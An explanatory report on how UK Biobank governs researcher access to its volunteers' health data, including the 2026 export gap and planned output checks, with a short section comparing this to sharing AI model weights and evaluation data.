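# UK Biobank's controlled access to sensitive data, and whether AI safety research could copy it

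## What UK Biobank is and how its funders built it

UK Biobank is a British charity that stores biological samples and health information from 500,000 volunteers and lets researchers around the world apply to use them. The volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, when they were 40 to 69 years old. The charity builds and looks after the collection and decides who may use it, but does no research itself. Under this system of controlled access, only approved people may use the collection, for approved purposes and under binding terms.

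That system rests on two early choices. Volunteers would consent once to health research in general, rather than to each study, and all researchers would apply on the same terms, whether they worked for a university or a company, in Britain or abroad.

### What the collection holds

UK Biobank used National Health Service (NHS) records to find people of the right age who lived near one of its assessment centres, and wrote to invite them. Laurie, Hunt and Richards (2009), in *UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council*, reported while recruitment was still under way that about 9% of those who received a letter agreed to take part. Participants spent some 90 minutes answering questions about their health, work, habits and family history, had their blood pressure, weight and bone density measured, and gave blood and urine samples. Conroy, Sellors and colleagues (2019), in *The advantages of UK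 Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research*, report that participants had lower rates of most diseases than people of similar age in the general population.

By mid-2011 the collection held about 2,000 facts on each person from that first visit. Later grants paid to sequence every volunteer's whole genome and to scan the brain, heart and other organs of 100,000 of them. UK Biobank also follows volunteers' health through hospital and general practice records and through cancer and death registers.

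UK Biobank was designed to measure people first and then follow their health over time. Researchers who start with people who are already ill have trouble telling whether a habit caused the disease or the disease changed the habit. By 2016, about 4,300 volunteers had developed dementia since joining, and Conroy and colleagues expected 43,400 by 2026. Each year of follow-up therefore makes the collection more useful and each person's record more revealing.

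### The founders and their money

UK Biobank's two main founders were Wellcome, a large medical charity, and the Medical Research Council (MRC), the public body that funds much of Britain's medical research. They decided to fund the project in 2002, together with the Department of Health and the Scottish Executive, according to *A contemporary history of the origins and development of UK Biobank 1998-2005* (Langan, 2007). In September 2003 a health minister told Parliament that Wellcome and the MRC planned to give up to £28 million each and the Department £5 million, £61 million in all, and that Scotland had offered another £0.5 million (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 September 2003 vol 410 cc1354-5W*, 2003). At the time, the founders were setting up a limited company with charitable status, and the Charity Commission was reviewing its articles.

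The founders paid close to what they had planned. The table shows the awards that UK Biobank (2024) lists for the pilot and main recruitment, and each funder's total for all purposes since. The percentages are calculated from those sums.

| Funder | Awards for 2004–2010 | Share | All awards to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | £26.8m | 45% | £132.0m |
| Medical Research Council | £26.8m | 45% | £303.2m |
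| Department of Health | £5.0m | 8% | £21.1m |
| Scottish Government | £0.5m | 1% | £0.5m |
| Northwest Development Agency | £0.5m | 1% | £0.5m |
| Welsh Government | £0.2m | under 1% | £0.2m |

The MRC and Wellcome began as equal funders, but the MRC has since contributed £171 million more than Wellcome. About £129 million of that difference was for infrastructure, mostly a move to a purpose-built site in Manchester. Wellcome put £20 million into the cloud platform on which researchers now analyse the data.

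UK Biobank puts its core funding at just over £180 million, about a third of the £537.8 million awarded by July 2024. This covers recruitment, storage, links to health records and opening the resource to researchers. Wellcome, the MRC, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, the British Heart Foundation and Cancer Research UK have committed core funding until 2029. Much of the rest of the £537.8 million paid for new data or new buildings. Companies have also paid for work outside that total, including a group led by the American firm Regeneron, which sequenced the volunteers' exomes, the parts of the genome that code for proteins. Conroy and colleagues, several of them UK Biobank staff, credit the policy of wide access for this investment. They have an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible, since a funder gets more research for its money when thousands of people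 can use the result.

Money also brought seats. The MRC, Wellcome, the Department of Health and Scotland's Chief Scientist Office each placed a representative on UK Biobank's board.

### One consent for every study

UK Biobank's *Consent* (2011), a manual for assessment-centre staff, reproduces the form that volunteers signed. By signing it, they gave permission for their samples and records to be stored and used "for health-related research purposes", even after their death. This is broad consent, which covers a field of research rather than a particular study. The founders had little choice if they wanted the collection to last, because, as UK Biobank's *Further information leaflet* told volunteers, it was "impossible to predict all of the uses" of their samples over the coming decades. Someone who trains software to read heart scans today may be relying on consent signed in 2008, before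 anyone could have described the project.

UK Biobank usually says that its volunteers agreed to "health-related research in the public interest", but the words "in the public interest" are not on the form. They appear in UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011), the rules for applicants, which treat the whole phrase as a paraphrase of the project's founding purpose. That purpose is to support research that improves the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness and promotes health "throughout society", and every applicant must explain how their research would serve it. "Public interest" is therefore a test that UK Biobank applies on the volunteers' behalf.

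The purpose comes from the Ethics and Governance Framework, whose third version dates from October 2007. An advisory group appointed by the funders worked it out alongside the scientific plan, after consulting the public, health professionals and specialists in law and ethics. In the summary by Laurie and colleagues, the framework

- makes UK Biobank the legal owner and steward of the database and samples;
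- commits it to protecting confidentiality, and lets volunteers withdraw at any time;
- obliges researchers to publish their findings and return their results for others to use;
- creates an independent Ethics and Governance Council to watch whether UK Biobank keeps to all this.

The council was meant to compensate for the limits of broad consent. An ordinary research ethics committee approves a project once, whereas UK Biobank would be making decisions for decades that participants could not foresee when they consented. The council could ask whether a "reasonable participant" would have expected a proposed use when signing. A government White Paper of 2003 had envisaged a committee with the power to veto uses of the data, but the council that began work in November 2004 could not stop a project. It could advise in private, send a formal statement of concern to the board or the funders, and,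 if that failed, go public. Publicity can be a real sanction for a charity that depends on goodwill. UK Biobank's funders paid for the council and approved its members, though Laurie and colleagues, who were its chair, secretary and vice-chair, insisted that it spoke "about UK Biobank, not for UK Biobank". Wellcome and the MRC later paid for a new Ethics Advisory Service, and by 2019 the committee that decides on access was taking its ethics advice from a group at Oxford University, on a consultancy basis.

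Volunteers kept one power, the right to withdraw. They can ask UK Biobank to stop contacting them, to also stop collecting new information about them, or to stop all further use of the data it already holds. Even in the last case, according to the staff manual, UK Biobank cannot remove a person's data from analyses that researchers have already done.

### The same terms for everyone

The 2011 procedures opened the resource to all "bona fide" researchers "without preferential or exclusive access for any person". Applicants from Britain and abroad, whether from charities, universities, governments or companies, faced the same criteria and paid on the same cost-recovery basis. Conroy and colleagues write that Wellcome and the MRC clearly intended this from the outset, and call the result "de-facto open-access".

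Researchers must apply for access to UK Biobank's records. The founders set the same requirements for every applicant, who has to belong to an approved research institution, propose health research in the public interest and sign a contract. By 2019 more than 10,000 researchers had registered, about three-quarters of them outside the UK and 12% from industry.

UK Biobank has made exceptions to equal treatment. A company that funds new measurements on the samples can use the results before other researchers get them. In 2019 this period of early access was nine months. UK Biobank also no longer charges everyone the same fees. By 2019 it was subsidising them for student projects and for research groups from poorer countries.

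How clearly volunteers agreed to commercial use is debatable. Conroy and colleagues say the consent makes clear that companies may use the resource on the same basis as academics. The consent form mentions commerce only once, where signers accept that they will not gain financially if research leads to a commercial treatment. But signers also confirm that they have read an information leaflet, so the form was not all they were told.

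Equal terms also meant that UK Biobank could not disadvantage applicants because of their country, including those from China. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how sellers offered volunteers' records on a consumer marketplace in China in April 2026.

### De-identified data and participant-level data

UK Biobank de-identifies a volunteer's record by replacing the name, NHS number and any other direct identifiers with a code. It keeps the details that researchers need. For example, the de-identified record of an invented volunteer, Margaret Hill, would still show that she is 58, smokes, has a blood pressure of 142 over 88 and went into hospital with a stroke in 2015.

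Participant-level data have one record per person. Margaret's record is participant-level whether or not her name is on it. An average blood pressure of 139 over 86 for 58-year-old women who smoke is a summary figure, because it contains no individual's record. UK Biobank publishes summary figures on its website, where anyone can read them. Approved researchers work with data that are both de-identified and participant-level, and the sellers offered this kind of data in 2026.

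De-identified data is not anonymous in the everyday sense. UK Biobank keeps the names, encrypted and open to very few of its staff, so that it can write to volunteers and add new hospital records to the right person's file. It also removes some indirect clues, such as a rare occupation or a doctor's free-text notes. But a neighbour who knew that Margaret had a stroke at a certain age, in a certain year, could in principle look for a matching record. Working out which person a record describes is called re-identification. The Material Transfer Agreement (MTA), the contract that a research institution signs before it may use the data, forbids researchers to try it. Volunteers at the assessment centres received a guarantee that researchers would use only "anonymised" data. The 2026 report uses the weaker and more accurate term "pseudonymised" for the same sort of data.

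### The Five Safes

People who run collections like this one often describe their safeguards with a checklist called the Five Safes, which began at the Office for National Statistics, Britain's statistical agency. According to Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, the agency's board received a proposal in early 2003 for a facility where academics could analyse confidential records under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a scheme that split the problem into four parts. The agency had added a fifth by 2008, and the scheme got its present name in the early 2010s. For a researcher who wants to know whether smoking raises the risk of dementia, the five questions would run roughly as follows.

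- **Safe projects:** is this a proper use of the data? A study of dementia is health research; a plan to set insurance premiums would be harder to defend.
- **Safe people:** can the data holder trust the researcher to follow the rules, and has the researcher had the training to do so?
- **Safe settings:** where will the analysis happen? A locked-down computing system gives more protection than a laptop.
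- **Safe data:** is there more detail than the study needs? Year of birth may do as well as the exact date.
- **Safe outputs:** could the published results expose someone? A table showing one dementia patient aged 41 in a small town might.

Green and Ritchie describe the five "safes" as controls that a data holder can tighten or loosen so long as the whole arrangement is sound, though the word "safe" wrongly suggests a standard that each one must meet. If anyone can download a file, the data holder has no control over people, settings or outputs, so all the protection has to come from removing detail from the data. In a secure facility with trained users and a check on every result, the data can keep nearly all their detail. A file that users download under licence falls in between, and Green and Ritchie would still expect its owner to cut the detail considerably, since nobody can see what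 happens to it afterwards.

The Five Safes framework helps show what UK Biobank's original design relied on. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded de-identified records and analysed them on their own institutions' computers. The founders' rules were fairly demanding about projects and people but left settings and outputs largely to the researcher, and the data stayed detailed enough to be useful. This design relied more on trust than either of the other arrangements did. That does not show the design was wrong, and Green and Ritchie themselves warn that an organisation can call itself "Five Safes compliant" without the label meaning anything.

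### Why AI safety researchers might look at this case

Researchers who study the risks of AI face a similar problem, because some of the material they need to examine is useful to many people but harmful if it spreads. One example is model internals, which include a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and its activations (the values it computes while running). Outside researchers could use these to look for hidden faults, but anyone who copies the weights has the model. Another example is hazardous evaluation data, meaning the questions, answers and transcripts that testers use to measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Some of this data could itself provide that help. As with health data, leaked copies of this material are very hard to recover. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since a leaked health record mainly threatens the person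 it describes, while a leaked model could threaten people who had no part in making it. But UK Biobank has given thousands of outside researchers access to sensitive material since 2012, and its failures and successes are on the public record.

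## How a research project gets access to the data

Suppose Elena Marsh, an epidemiologist at a Canadian university, wants to know whether traffic noise at night makes people more likely to develop dementia. Marsh and her study are fictional, but she follows the steps that UK Biobank set for applicants before it suspended access in April 2026. She needs hospital records, brain scans, genetic data and the fairly exact location of each volunteer's home. Anyone who held all of this data in raw form could recognise many of the volunteers.

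UK Biobank set out the procedure in its inquiry report of June 2026. The chair of its Access Committee, which decides on applications, was a member of the inquiry, so the report is an insider's description of how the system should run. But the inquiry conceded that some of the rules had no technical checks to enforce them.

### Checks on the university and its staff

UK Biobank approves institutions before it considers their projects. Marsh's university must show a track record of legitimate health research. It must also operate from a country that complies with international regulations and is not under British, American or EU sanctions. Marsh needs an affiliation with a recognised research organisation. The access team runs background checks on her and puts her name and the university's through sanctions-screening software. UK Biobank has also discussed certain categories of applicant with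 government bodies, including the National Protective Security Authority and the Research Collaboration Advice Team, which advises universities on the security risks of working with foreign partners.

Each colleague who will handle the data must also register, and Marsh must list them all on her application. Such checks can show that a person is real, works where she claims to and is not under sanctions, but they show little about how she will behave two years later or who else in the laboratory might use her account.

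### The application

Marsh applies through an online system. She has to supply

- a summary of the research she intends to do;
- confirmation that it is health-related and in the public interest;
- the tier of data she requires;
- a description of any new data or variables her work will create.

The researcher must also agree to publish her findings and return her results to UK Biobank. She submits the proposal with a list of the data-fields she wants. Each data-field holds one kind of information, such as hospital diagnoses. UK Biobank gives every application its own number, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide by DNAnexus, the American company that runs UK Biobank's cloud platform. All later work takes place under that number.

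UK Biobank's epidemiologists and Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford University, both review the project. Ethox advises the Access Committee, and its director attends the committee's meetings. If the committee is unsure, it can consult UK Biobank's Ethics Advisory Committee or a panel of participants, though a study of noise and dementia would probably not need that. Marsh does not need separate approval from a research ethics committee, because UK Biobank's general approval covers the projects it accepts. This saves researchers a good deal of duplicated work and makes UK Biobank's own review more important.

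Initially, from 2012, applicants had to state a hypothesis in advance and received only the datasets needed to test it. When UK Biobank acquired genotype data in 2016–17, which record the points in the genome where people commonly differ, the Access Committee began to accept exploratory projects meant to generate hypotheses and to give them broad datasets. This suited genetics, where researchers often compare a disease with a very large number of variants because they do not know which ones matter. Applications from abroad rose substantially, especially from the United States.

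The change also made the statement of purpose a weaker limit on which data a project can get. A reviewer can judge whether ten fields fit a question about traffic noise, but if the purpose is to explore the causes of dementia, almost any field might be relevant. UK Biobank publishes a summary of every approved project on its website, so volunteers can at least see what researchers proposed to do.

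Marsh's fee depends on the tier of data she has chosen. UK Biobank introduced the current type of contract and a new scale of fees in 2021, according to its *Transitional Arrangements and FAQs*. Since 2022 it has included imaging data in the Tier 2 price to encourage people to work on the platform, so Marsh would pay nothing extra for brain scans. She would pay for storage and computing as she used them. If she later wanted a higher tier, her university would need a new quotation and contract.

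### The contract and the reporting duties

Marsh's university, not Marsh, signs the Material Transfer Agreement (MTA). UK Biobank does not negotiate the MTA's terms and releases nothing until the university has signed. If Marsh has collaborators at two other universities, each of those universities signs its own agreement. An MTA normally lasts three years.

Under the MTA the university may use the data only for the approved research. If Marsh used the same records to study asthma, she would breach the contract, even though UK Biobank would probably have approved an asthma study if she had applied for one. The university also may not sell, give away or sub-license the data, or disclose them to anyone unauthorised. It must keep them secure and delete them when the project ends.

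Since 2024, researchers have also had to complete training before they can log in. It includes the Medical Research Council's course on confidentiality and data protection, and lessons in using the platform. UK Biobank had to train tens of thousands of existing researchers in the second half of 2024, and it wanted to teach them to use the platform well as much as to remind them of the rules.

Every year the university must report on the project's progress, confirm that everyone with access has registered, name any affiliated companies or outside data processors, and formally declare that it is complying with the MTA. UK Biobank can suspend an institution that fails to report. The university writes these declarations itself, and only once a year, so UK Biobank overstates their value for oversight when it calls them "a real-time mechanism".

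UK Biobank's own staff compare a project's papers and patents with what the Access Committee approved, and check whether the registered researchers are among the authors. If Marsh published a paper on noise and house prices, they would ask her university to explain. These checks can only catch misuse that leads to a publication or a patent.

Marsh must also return the data she derives to UK Biobank. If she works out a noise level for each volunteer's home, for example, UK Biobank can offer those figures to the next researcher who studies sleep or heart disease. At the end of the three years, she files a final report, and her university must confirm that it has deleted any participant-level data it holds. The MTA allows UK Biobank to audit deletions, and the 2026 inquiry recommended that it do so, choosing projects by risk.

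### What Marsh receives

UK Biobank keeps a permanent identifier for each volunteer and never releases it. Marsh sees a seven-digit code instead, and the system gives each volunteer a new code for every application. Margaret Hill, the invented volunteer with the stroke, might be 2481903 in Marsh's data and 5016227 in a study of arthritis. Two research groups therefore cannot join their files by matching the codes, though they could still try to match volunteers by comparing the rest of the data.

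UK Biobank can also work out which project received leaked data by comparing the separate codes in it with its own records. Its analysts did this with the records that sellers advertised in April 2026. The codes don't show which person took the data, so staff still have to ask the institution.

The de-identification protocol withholds direct identifiers, rare occupations, free-text notes, the name of any hospital that admitted a volunteer, and any date that could reveal an exact date of birth.

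A brain scan also captures the shape of the face, so by default UK Biobank releases only scans on which it has blurred the facial features.

Participants' home locations are the hardest part of Marsh's request. UK Biobank releases them only when a researcher asks, as either a one-kilometre grid square or a small census area. It never gives one project both, because the overlap could narrow down where someone lives. In thinly populated places, the grid squares are ten kilometres wide. Areas this large are useless for a study of traffic noise, since one side of a street may be far louder than the other.

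Under the protocol, UK Biobank can get round this by supplying finer locations through a separate project, with new codes so that nobody can link them to the main dataset. Researchers can already do this to estimate air pollution, and it would work equally well for noise. Marsh would calculate a noise level for each location and send the results back. UK Biobank would group the values so that no row was unique, then add them to the main collection. She would then have the noise level for each volunteer in her study without seeing a precise location beside a medical record.

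This kind of compromise isn't possible with genetic data, because a genome is unique to its owner however UK Biobank labels it. In its protocol, UK Biobank accepts the risk that someone could identify a volunteer from their genome, because that would require a second copy of the volunteer's genetic sequence with a name attached. It considers the risk relatively small, and advises volunteers to be careful about joining other large genetic databases.

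Some genetic files cover many people at once, and the entries of volunteers who have withdrawn remain in them. Researchers have to exclude these entries themselves, but on the platform DNAnexus relabels them with codes such as W000001 to help researchers do so.

UK Biobank also advises researchers to merge sparse categories in their results, suppress very small numbers, and round counts to the nearest five or more coarsely. Public websites that let visitors browse summary statistics should have at least 100 participants in every cell. Marsh would have to apply this guidance herself.

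These steps make it harder to recognise a participant, but each record still contains years of diagnoses and measurements. Participants' privacy therefore depends a good deal on where Marsh keeps the data while she works.

### From downloads to the platform

If Marsh had applied in 2014, she would have downloaded a copy of her dataset and analysed it on her university's computers. UK Biobank says this was because the software and computing services behind today's secure data environments did not exist in 2012. The idea of such environments was older, as the Office for National Statistics' plans show, but UK Biobank needed one that could serve researchers all over the world.

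UK Biobank says that the download system followed the Five Safes. It counts the MTA's security terms as "safe settings" and its own review of publications as "safe outputs". Both are weak versions of those controls, because the data had been outside UK Biobank's control for months or years by the time it reviewed a paper.

The system changed because the data was becoming too large for most institutions to store. In 2019 UK Research and Innovation (the Medical Research Council's parent body), Wellcome and four companies paid to sequence the whole genomes of all 500,000 volunteers. Wellcome's £20 million was for a platform to hold the results. In its specification for suppliers, UK Biobank expected the collection to reach about 15 petabytes (15 million gigabytes) within five years. Researchers would have to "bring their analyses to the data" instead of keeping their own copies.

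UK Biobank hired DNAnexus to build the Research Analysis Platform on Amazon's cloud servers in Britain. The four companies could use it from late 2020. It launched publicly on 28 September 2021, when DNAnexus' *Innovative cloud-based research analysis platform launched to increase scale and accessibility* (2021) promised that approved researchers could analyse the whole database "securely, in the cloud, from anywhere in the world". Wellcome later praised the secure storage too, in a statement quoted in UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*, but presented the platform mainly as a source of tools for analysing so much data.

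On the platform, Marsh would create a workspace under her application number. The system would fill it with the fields UK Biobank had approved for her, which can take from 20 minutes to a day. Answers and health records would arrive in a database, and scans and genomes as separate files. She could share the workspace only with people listed on her application, and she could not copy data into another application's workspace.

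These controls govern who can access the data, but they did much less to limit what researchers could download. UK Biobank acknowledges that in 2020–21 it concentrated on ensuring that only approved researchers had access, not on stopping downloads. Whole genomes never left the platform, and the MTA forbade researchers to download genome or exome sequence files from it. Researchers could still download most other data, from the platform or through the old system, so for nearly three years Marsh could have worked on the platform, at home, or both.

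Use of the platform still grew quickly. According to a contract notice from UK Biobank, fewer than 50 researchers used it in February 2021 and about 16,500 in 2025. Much of the later growth followed from a decision in May 2024 to make the platform the default. UK Biobank told researchers on 5 July that new projects would have to work there and that it would allow further downloads only in very limited circumstances.

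| Period | Where researchers worked | What they could take away |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021 | Their own institutions' computers | The data UK Biobank supplied |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | Their own computers or the platform | Most supplied data, but not whole genomes |
| Mid-2024 to April 2026 | The platform, with some exemptions | Results and other files they had made themselves |

Imaging researchers objected to the new rule because the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank created exemptions, and about 200 institutions obtained them. Most exemptions last until the end of 2026. Marsh could have applied for one because of her brain scans.

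When UK Biobank changed its policy, it let existing projects keep their downloaded copies of the data until their contracts ended. It had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects between 2012 and mid-2024, and about 3,000 of those were still running when the policy changed. About 1,200 had yet to finish in April 2026, and the last was due to end in April 2027. The move to a platform would therefore need three years to take full effect, even if every project deleted its data on time.

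### The unchecked exports

To enforce the 2024 policy, UK Biobank marked every data file it supplied as non-downloadable. New workspaces had this restriction from the start, and during August 2024 DNAnexus applied it to the thousands of existing ones. If Marsh tried to download the hospital records UK Biobank had placed in her workspace, the platform would block the download.

Researchers also had to be able to take their own work off the platform to publish it, because scientific journals expect summary statistics and other results. The platform therefore let users export files they had made, and nothing checked whether those files contained participant-level data. UK Biobank believes the records advertised in April 2026 left the platform this way.

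The MTA and the training told researchers not to do it. DNAnexus also monitored the platform for unusual downloads, but alerted UK Biobank only after they had happened. The alerts led to some improvements, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. In its user guide, DNAnexus warned that the restrictions on downloading "are not comprehensive" and that researchers must obey the MTA even where the platform would not stop them from breaking it.

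In the field's usual sense, a secure data environment is one where outputs are checked before release. Until 2026 the platform did not have this check, so it was halfway between a download service and a secure data environment. The largest files stayed on the platform, and UK Biobank had a log of activity, which it had never had for data on a university's own computers. For tables small enough to export, the main protection was still the researcher's promise.

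UK Biobank knew about the gap before the first known use of it to sell data. It began working with an outside consultancy on a specification for output checks in March 2025 and invited bids in February 2026, two months before it learned of the listings. It wrote in the tender, *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), that the checks would reduce the risk of "advertent and inadvertent data breaches".

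NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had already insisted on such checks for records from general practitioners (GPs). In 2025 it agreed with UK Biobank and the government that these records would not be available on the platform until output checking was in place. Hospital records and questionnaire answers stayed on the platform without it, although the risk of export was much the same. A condition is probably easier to set on data that nobody has yet handed over than on data that thousands of people are already using.

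UK Biobank had a wider reason to comply. It might need the output checks to get NHS certification, and might need that certification to keep receiving linked health records, according to its notice to suppliers, *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform*, last updated in December 2025.

### The planned airlock

Output checking means inspecting every file that a researcher wants to take out. UK Biobank calls its planned system an airlock, because a file will have to wait in a separate space until it passes. UK Biobank is buying the system in two parts. The workflow part will receive Marsh's request, move her files securely and give staff a screen for handling them. The other part, a "decision engine", will assess whether the files are safe to release.

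The decision engine will combine two scores. One program will check the files for sensitive information, using rules and thresholds that UK Biobank can adjust, and score how much they disclose. Another will score the researcher's credibility from her record with UK Biobank and on the platform. The engine will then mark each request green (pass), red (fail) or amber (unclear). A person will review amber requests, and the researcher's score will help determine how that review proceeds.

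Most of Marsh's work should be easy to check. A reviewer can readily tell that a chart of dementia rates at five noise levels is harmless and that a table with a row for each volunteer is not. An AI model she has trained on the records would be harder to assess. UK Biobank's inquiry concluded that there was "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce the participant-level data it had learned from. A check that looked only for rows of personal data might let the model through.

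The credibility score describes the registered user, so it could mislead reviewers if somebody else were using the account. Two of the hospitals involved told UK Biobank that this had happened before the 2026 listings. The score could save reviewers time on honest requests, but the file inspection has to work without it.

By February 2026, UK Biobank's researchers had produced more than 20,000 publications, 5,000 of them in the previous year. UK Biobank chose automation because it judged that checking so much output by hand was "neither desirable nor feasible". It estimated the decision engine contract at £2 million over three years, with an option to extend to six. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026) records that it chose a supplier on 22 May 2026 and published details of the contract on 28 August. Stotles' *"Airlock" Output Checking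 System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner*, an entry on a site that tracks public contracts, names the supplier as Kainos Software. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System UI and Workflow Development Partner* (2026) shows that it announced the award of the workflow contract on 6 July.

The inquiry gave two dates for the finished system. In places it promised "early 2027", but its detailed timetable had the workflow ready in October or November 2026 and the decision engine between April and June 2027. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), later repeated the aim of early 2027 in *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers. The detailed timetable looks like the safer guide, because UK Biobank's other forecasts have slipped. When UK Biobank closed the platform in April, it told researchers to expect access again in the first part of May, but later moved that to September.

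NHS England was to assess the platform for accreditation as a secure data environment by the end of 2027. UK Biobank intends to start buying a replacement for the whole platform that year and to bring it into use in 2028, so the airlock will have to work with two platforms within a short time.

UK Biobank plans to check results manually until the automated system arrives. Collins told researchers that they would not be able to download any results when the platform first reopened, and that manual checks would follow later in 2026, with limited capacity. Manual checking was therefore possible if researchers accepted a long wait, although the February tender had implied otherwise. UK Biobank extended all projects and computing credits by six months to make up for the closure.

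UK Biobank set three conditions for letting anyone back onto its platform, listed in its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied, and each project and institution had to have met its own obligations. UK Biobank was also adding controls on what researchers could upload from untrusted sources. Meanwhile, the government raised its expectations of everyone who holds such data. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, advises them on making it available to approved users. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) notes that the guidance centres on the Five Safes.

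On 22 October 2026 Collins announced that an independent security company had cleared the platform, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November. UK Biobank was then still waiting for approval from the government and the national bodies that control health data. Universities have begun to prepare for a return. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited the university's researchers to a session on 16 December about the "staged reopening" and what they would be able to take off the platform. If Marsh's training and her university's reports and deletions were in order, she could resume her analysis once her turn came, but she could not take anything out, even a chart, until the manual checks began.

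## The case for wide access based on trust and contract

From 2012 to 2024 UK Biobank vetted researchers, bound their institutions by contract and then largely trusted them with the data. For the people who ran, funded and used the collection, the case for this approach was that a health dataset is useful only when someone analyses it, that nobody can predict whose analysis will matter, and that each extra check keeps some capable people out.

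### Nobody can predict which project will pay off

Rory Collins, who took on the job of delivering UK Biobank in 2005, said in an interview for Scientia's *UK Biobank* that the aim was for the largest possible number of scientists around the world to use their "expertise and imagination" on the data. The project produced few results for years because it had to wait for healthy participants to fall ill. When the funders asked at a ten-year review what it had achieved so far, Collins replied "Nothing", according to Statecraft's *How the UK Biobank was built*.

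Some of the later findings would have been hard to plan for. UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 describes a study of 60,000 volunteers born around the time of Britain's post-war sugar rationing. Those who ate little sugar in early childhood were less likely to have type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure later in life. UK Biobank had not recruited them to study rationing, but they happened to be the right age when researchers thought of the question years later.

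Because no committee can pick the best projects beforehand, supporters of wide access would rather UK Biobank admit many teams with different training than serve a few strong ones and watch them closely. Variety probably matters more than numbers, because a tenth group of geneticists running a familiar analysis adds less than the first eye specialist or economist.

UK Biobank followed this logic when it approved applications. In 2019 Conroy and colleagues reported that it approved 99% of applications that asked only for data. Reviewers checked that a project was viable and met the rules, but did not try to predict whether it would succeed. Some people involved thought even this process was too strict. Slides about it, published by NIH, the US government's medical research agency, describe it as "unduly complex" and suggest that limiting the data's use to one approved project might be "too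 restrictive of researchers' imagination".

John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that needless restriction delays discoveries and slows progress for patients, and that these effects "are rarely visible, but no less real for that". A patient whose treatment arrives three years late because of an access application never learns the reason, and so can't complain to UK Biobank as a volunteer whose record leaked could. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, because nobody can count the discoveries that researchers would have made under easier rules.

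Supporters also say that volunteers gave their data for people to use. Only 240 withdrew in the year to September 2025, bringing the total since the start to 1,921, or 0.4% of volunteers. This is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because staying enrolled takes no effort. Still, a policy that volunteers widely disliked would probably have led more of them to withdraw. These figures predate the listings of April 2026.

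### What heavier checks would cost

In 2012 an applicant had to fill in a preliminary form, pay, wait for approval, and then do it all again with a longer form. In 2013 researchers waited 69 weeks between applying and receiving data. A doctoral student with three years of funding would have spent 16 months of it waiting. UK Biobank merged the forms and let its scientific staff approve routine applications, and by the end of 2018 the wait was down to 24 weeks.

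Small costs can matter too. In 2023 UK Biobank set up a fund, backed by drug companies, to pay the access fees of researchers in poorer countries. By August 2025 the fund had allocated about $39,000 to 60 projects, or about $650 each, and had helped 148 researchers. It supports more than half of the current projects in the countries it covers. Some of those teams might have found the money elsewhere, but if a $650 cost can keep a team out, an expensive compliance process would exclude many more.

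Checking results would also be expensive for UK Biobank. In its inquiry report, UK Biobank (2026) estimated that inspecting every exported file by hand would need more than 80 full-time staff, compared with just over 315 staff in the whole organisation in 2025. If it passed the cost on in fees, large universities and drug companies could pay more easily than small laboratories.

Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that some work could not move to the platform. Researchers in her field train models directly on the scans, which can take months, and she said this work would stop without an exemption. She also asked why thousands of honest researchers should face more restrictions because of a few people's behaviour. Thomas declared her interest as an imaging researcher, but about 200 institutions obtained exemptions, so the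 difficulty was evidently real for some users.

But downloads also excluded people, because a research group needed its own storage and computers to use them. Conroy and colleagues expected a shared platform to help groups without such equipment, and *New Horizons*, a review of UK Biobank's value to research on hormones and metabolism, made the same point after the platform opened. The needs of small teams are therefore a clearer argument for low fees and quick decisions than for downloads.

 

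The interests of small teams therefore support low fees and quick decisions more clearly than they support downloads.

The funders seem to have agreed. They wanted a wide range of users, and the MRC's executive chair and Wellcome's head of population studies both attended a meeting that UK Biobank held in Beijing in 2019 to encourage Chinese researchers to apply. But the MRC and Wellcome also strongly supported the 2024 decision to make the platform the default. Danesh and the cancer researcher Charles Swanton backed the move to a secure environment too, though Swanton, who uses the data, warned that treating every researcher as a risk "would throttle the science". By 2026 these defenders of wide access were arguing for many users and workable rules, but no longer for sending out copies of the data.

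### What researchers have produced

By September 2025 UK Biobank had approved 7,653 applications, and more than 3,800 projects were under way. It counted over 22,000 active researchers in more than 60 countries. They had published more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers, up from about 600 by mid-2019, and other authors had cited their work more than 500,000 times. UK Biobank also counts more than 750 patents that draw on its data.

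UK Biobank had 27,000 registered researchers at the end of 2021, but that count includes people who had finished their work or never began it. About 15,000 had trained to use the platform by September 2025, and about 3,000 used it in a typical month.

Several of the best-known results came from outside Britain. In *Why responsible international data sharing can help us all*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, cites a Chinese team that found patterns of blood proteins that predict dementia more than ten years before diagnosis. Another group found that type 1 diabetes, which doctors had thought of as a childhood disease, begins at about the same rate at every age up to 60. Collins says this finding changed how doctors diagnose and treat the disease. In 2025 researchers published an AI system, trained on the volunteers' medical histories, that forecasts a person's chances of getting each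 of more than 1,000 diseases over the next 20 years.

Many of these findings help predict illness but do not yet help treat it. However, hospitals use software developed with UK Biobank's heart scans in routine cardiac care, and NHS memory clinics use brain-imaging techniques that came out of the project.

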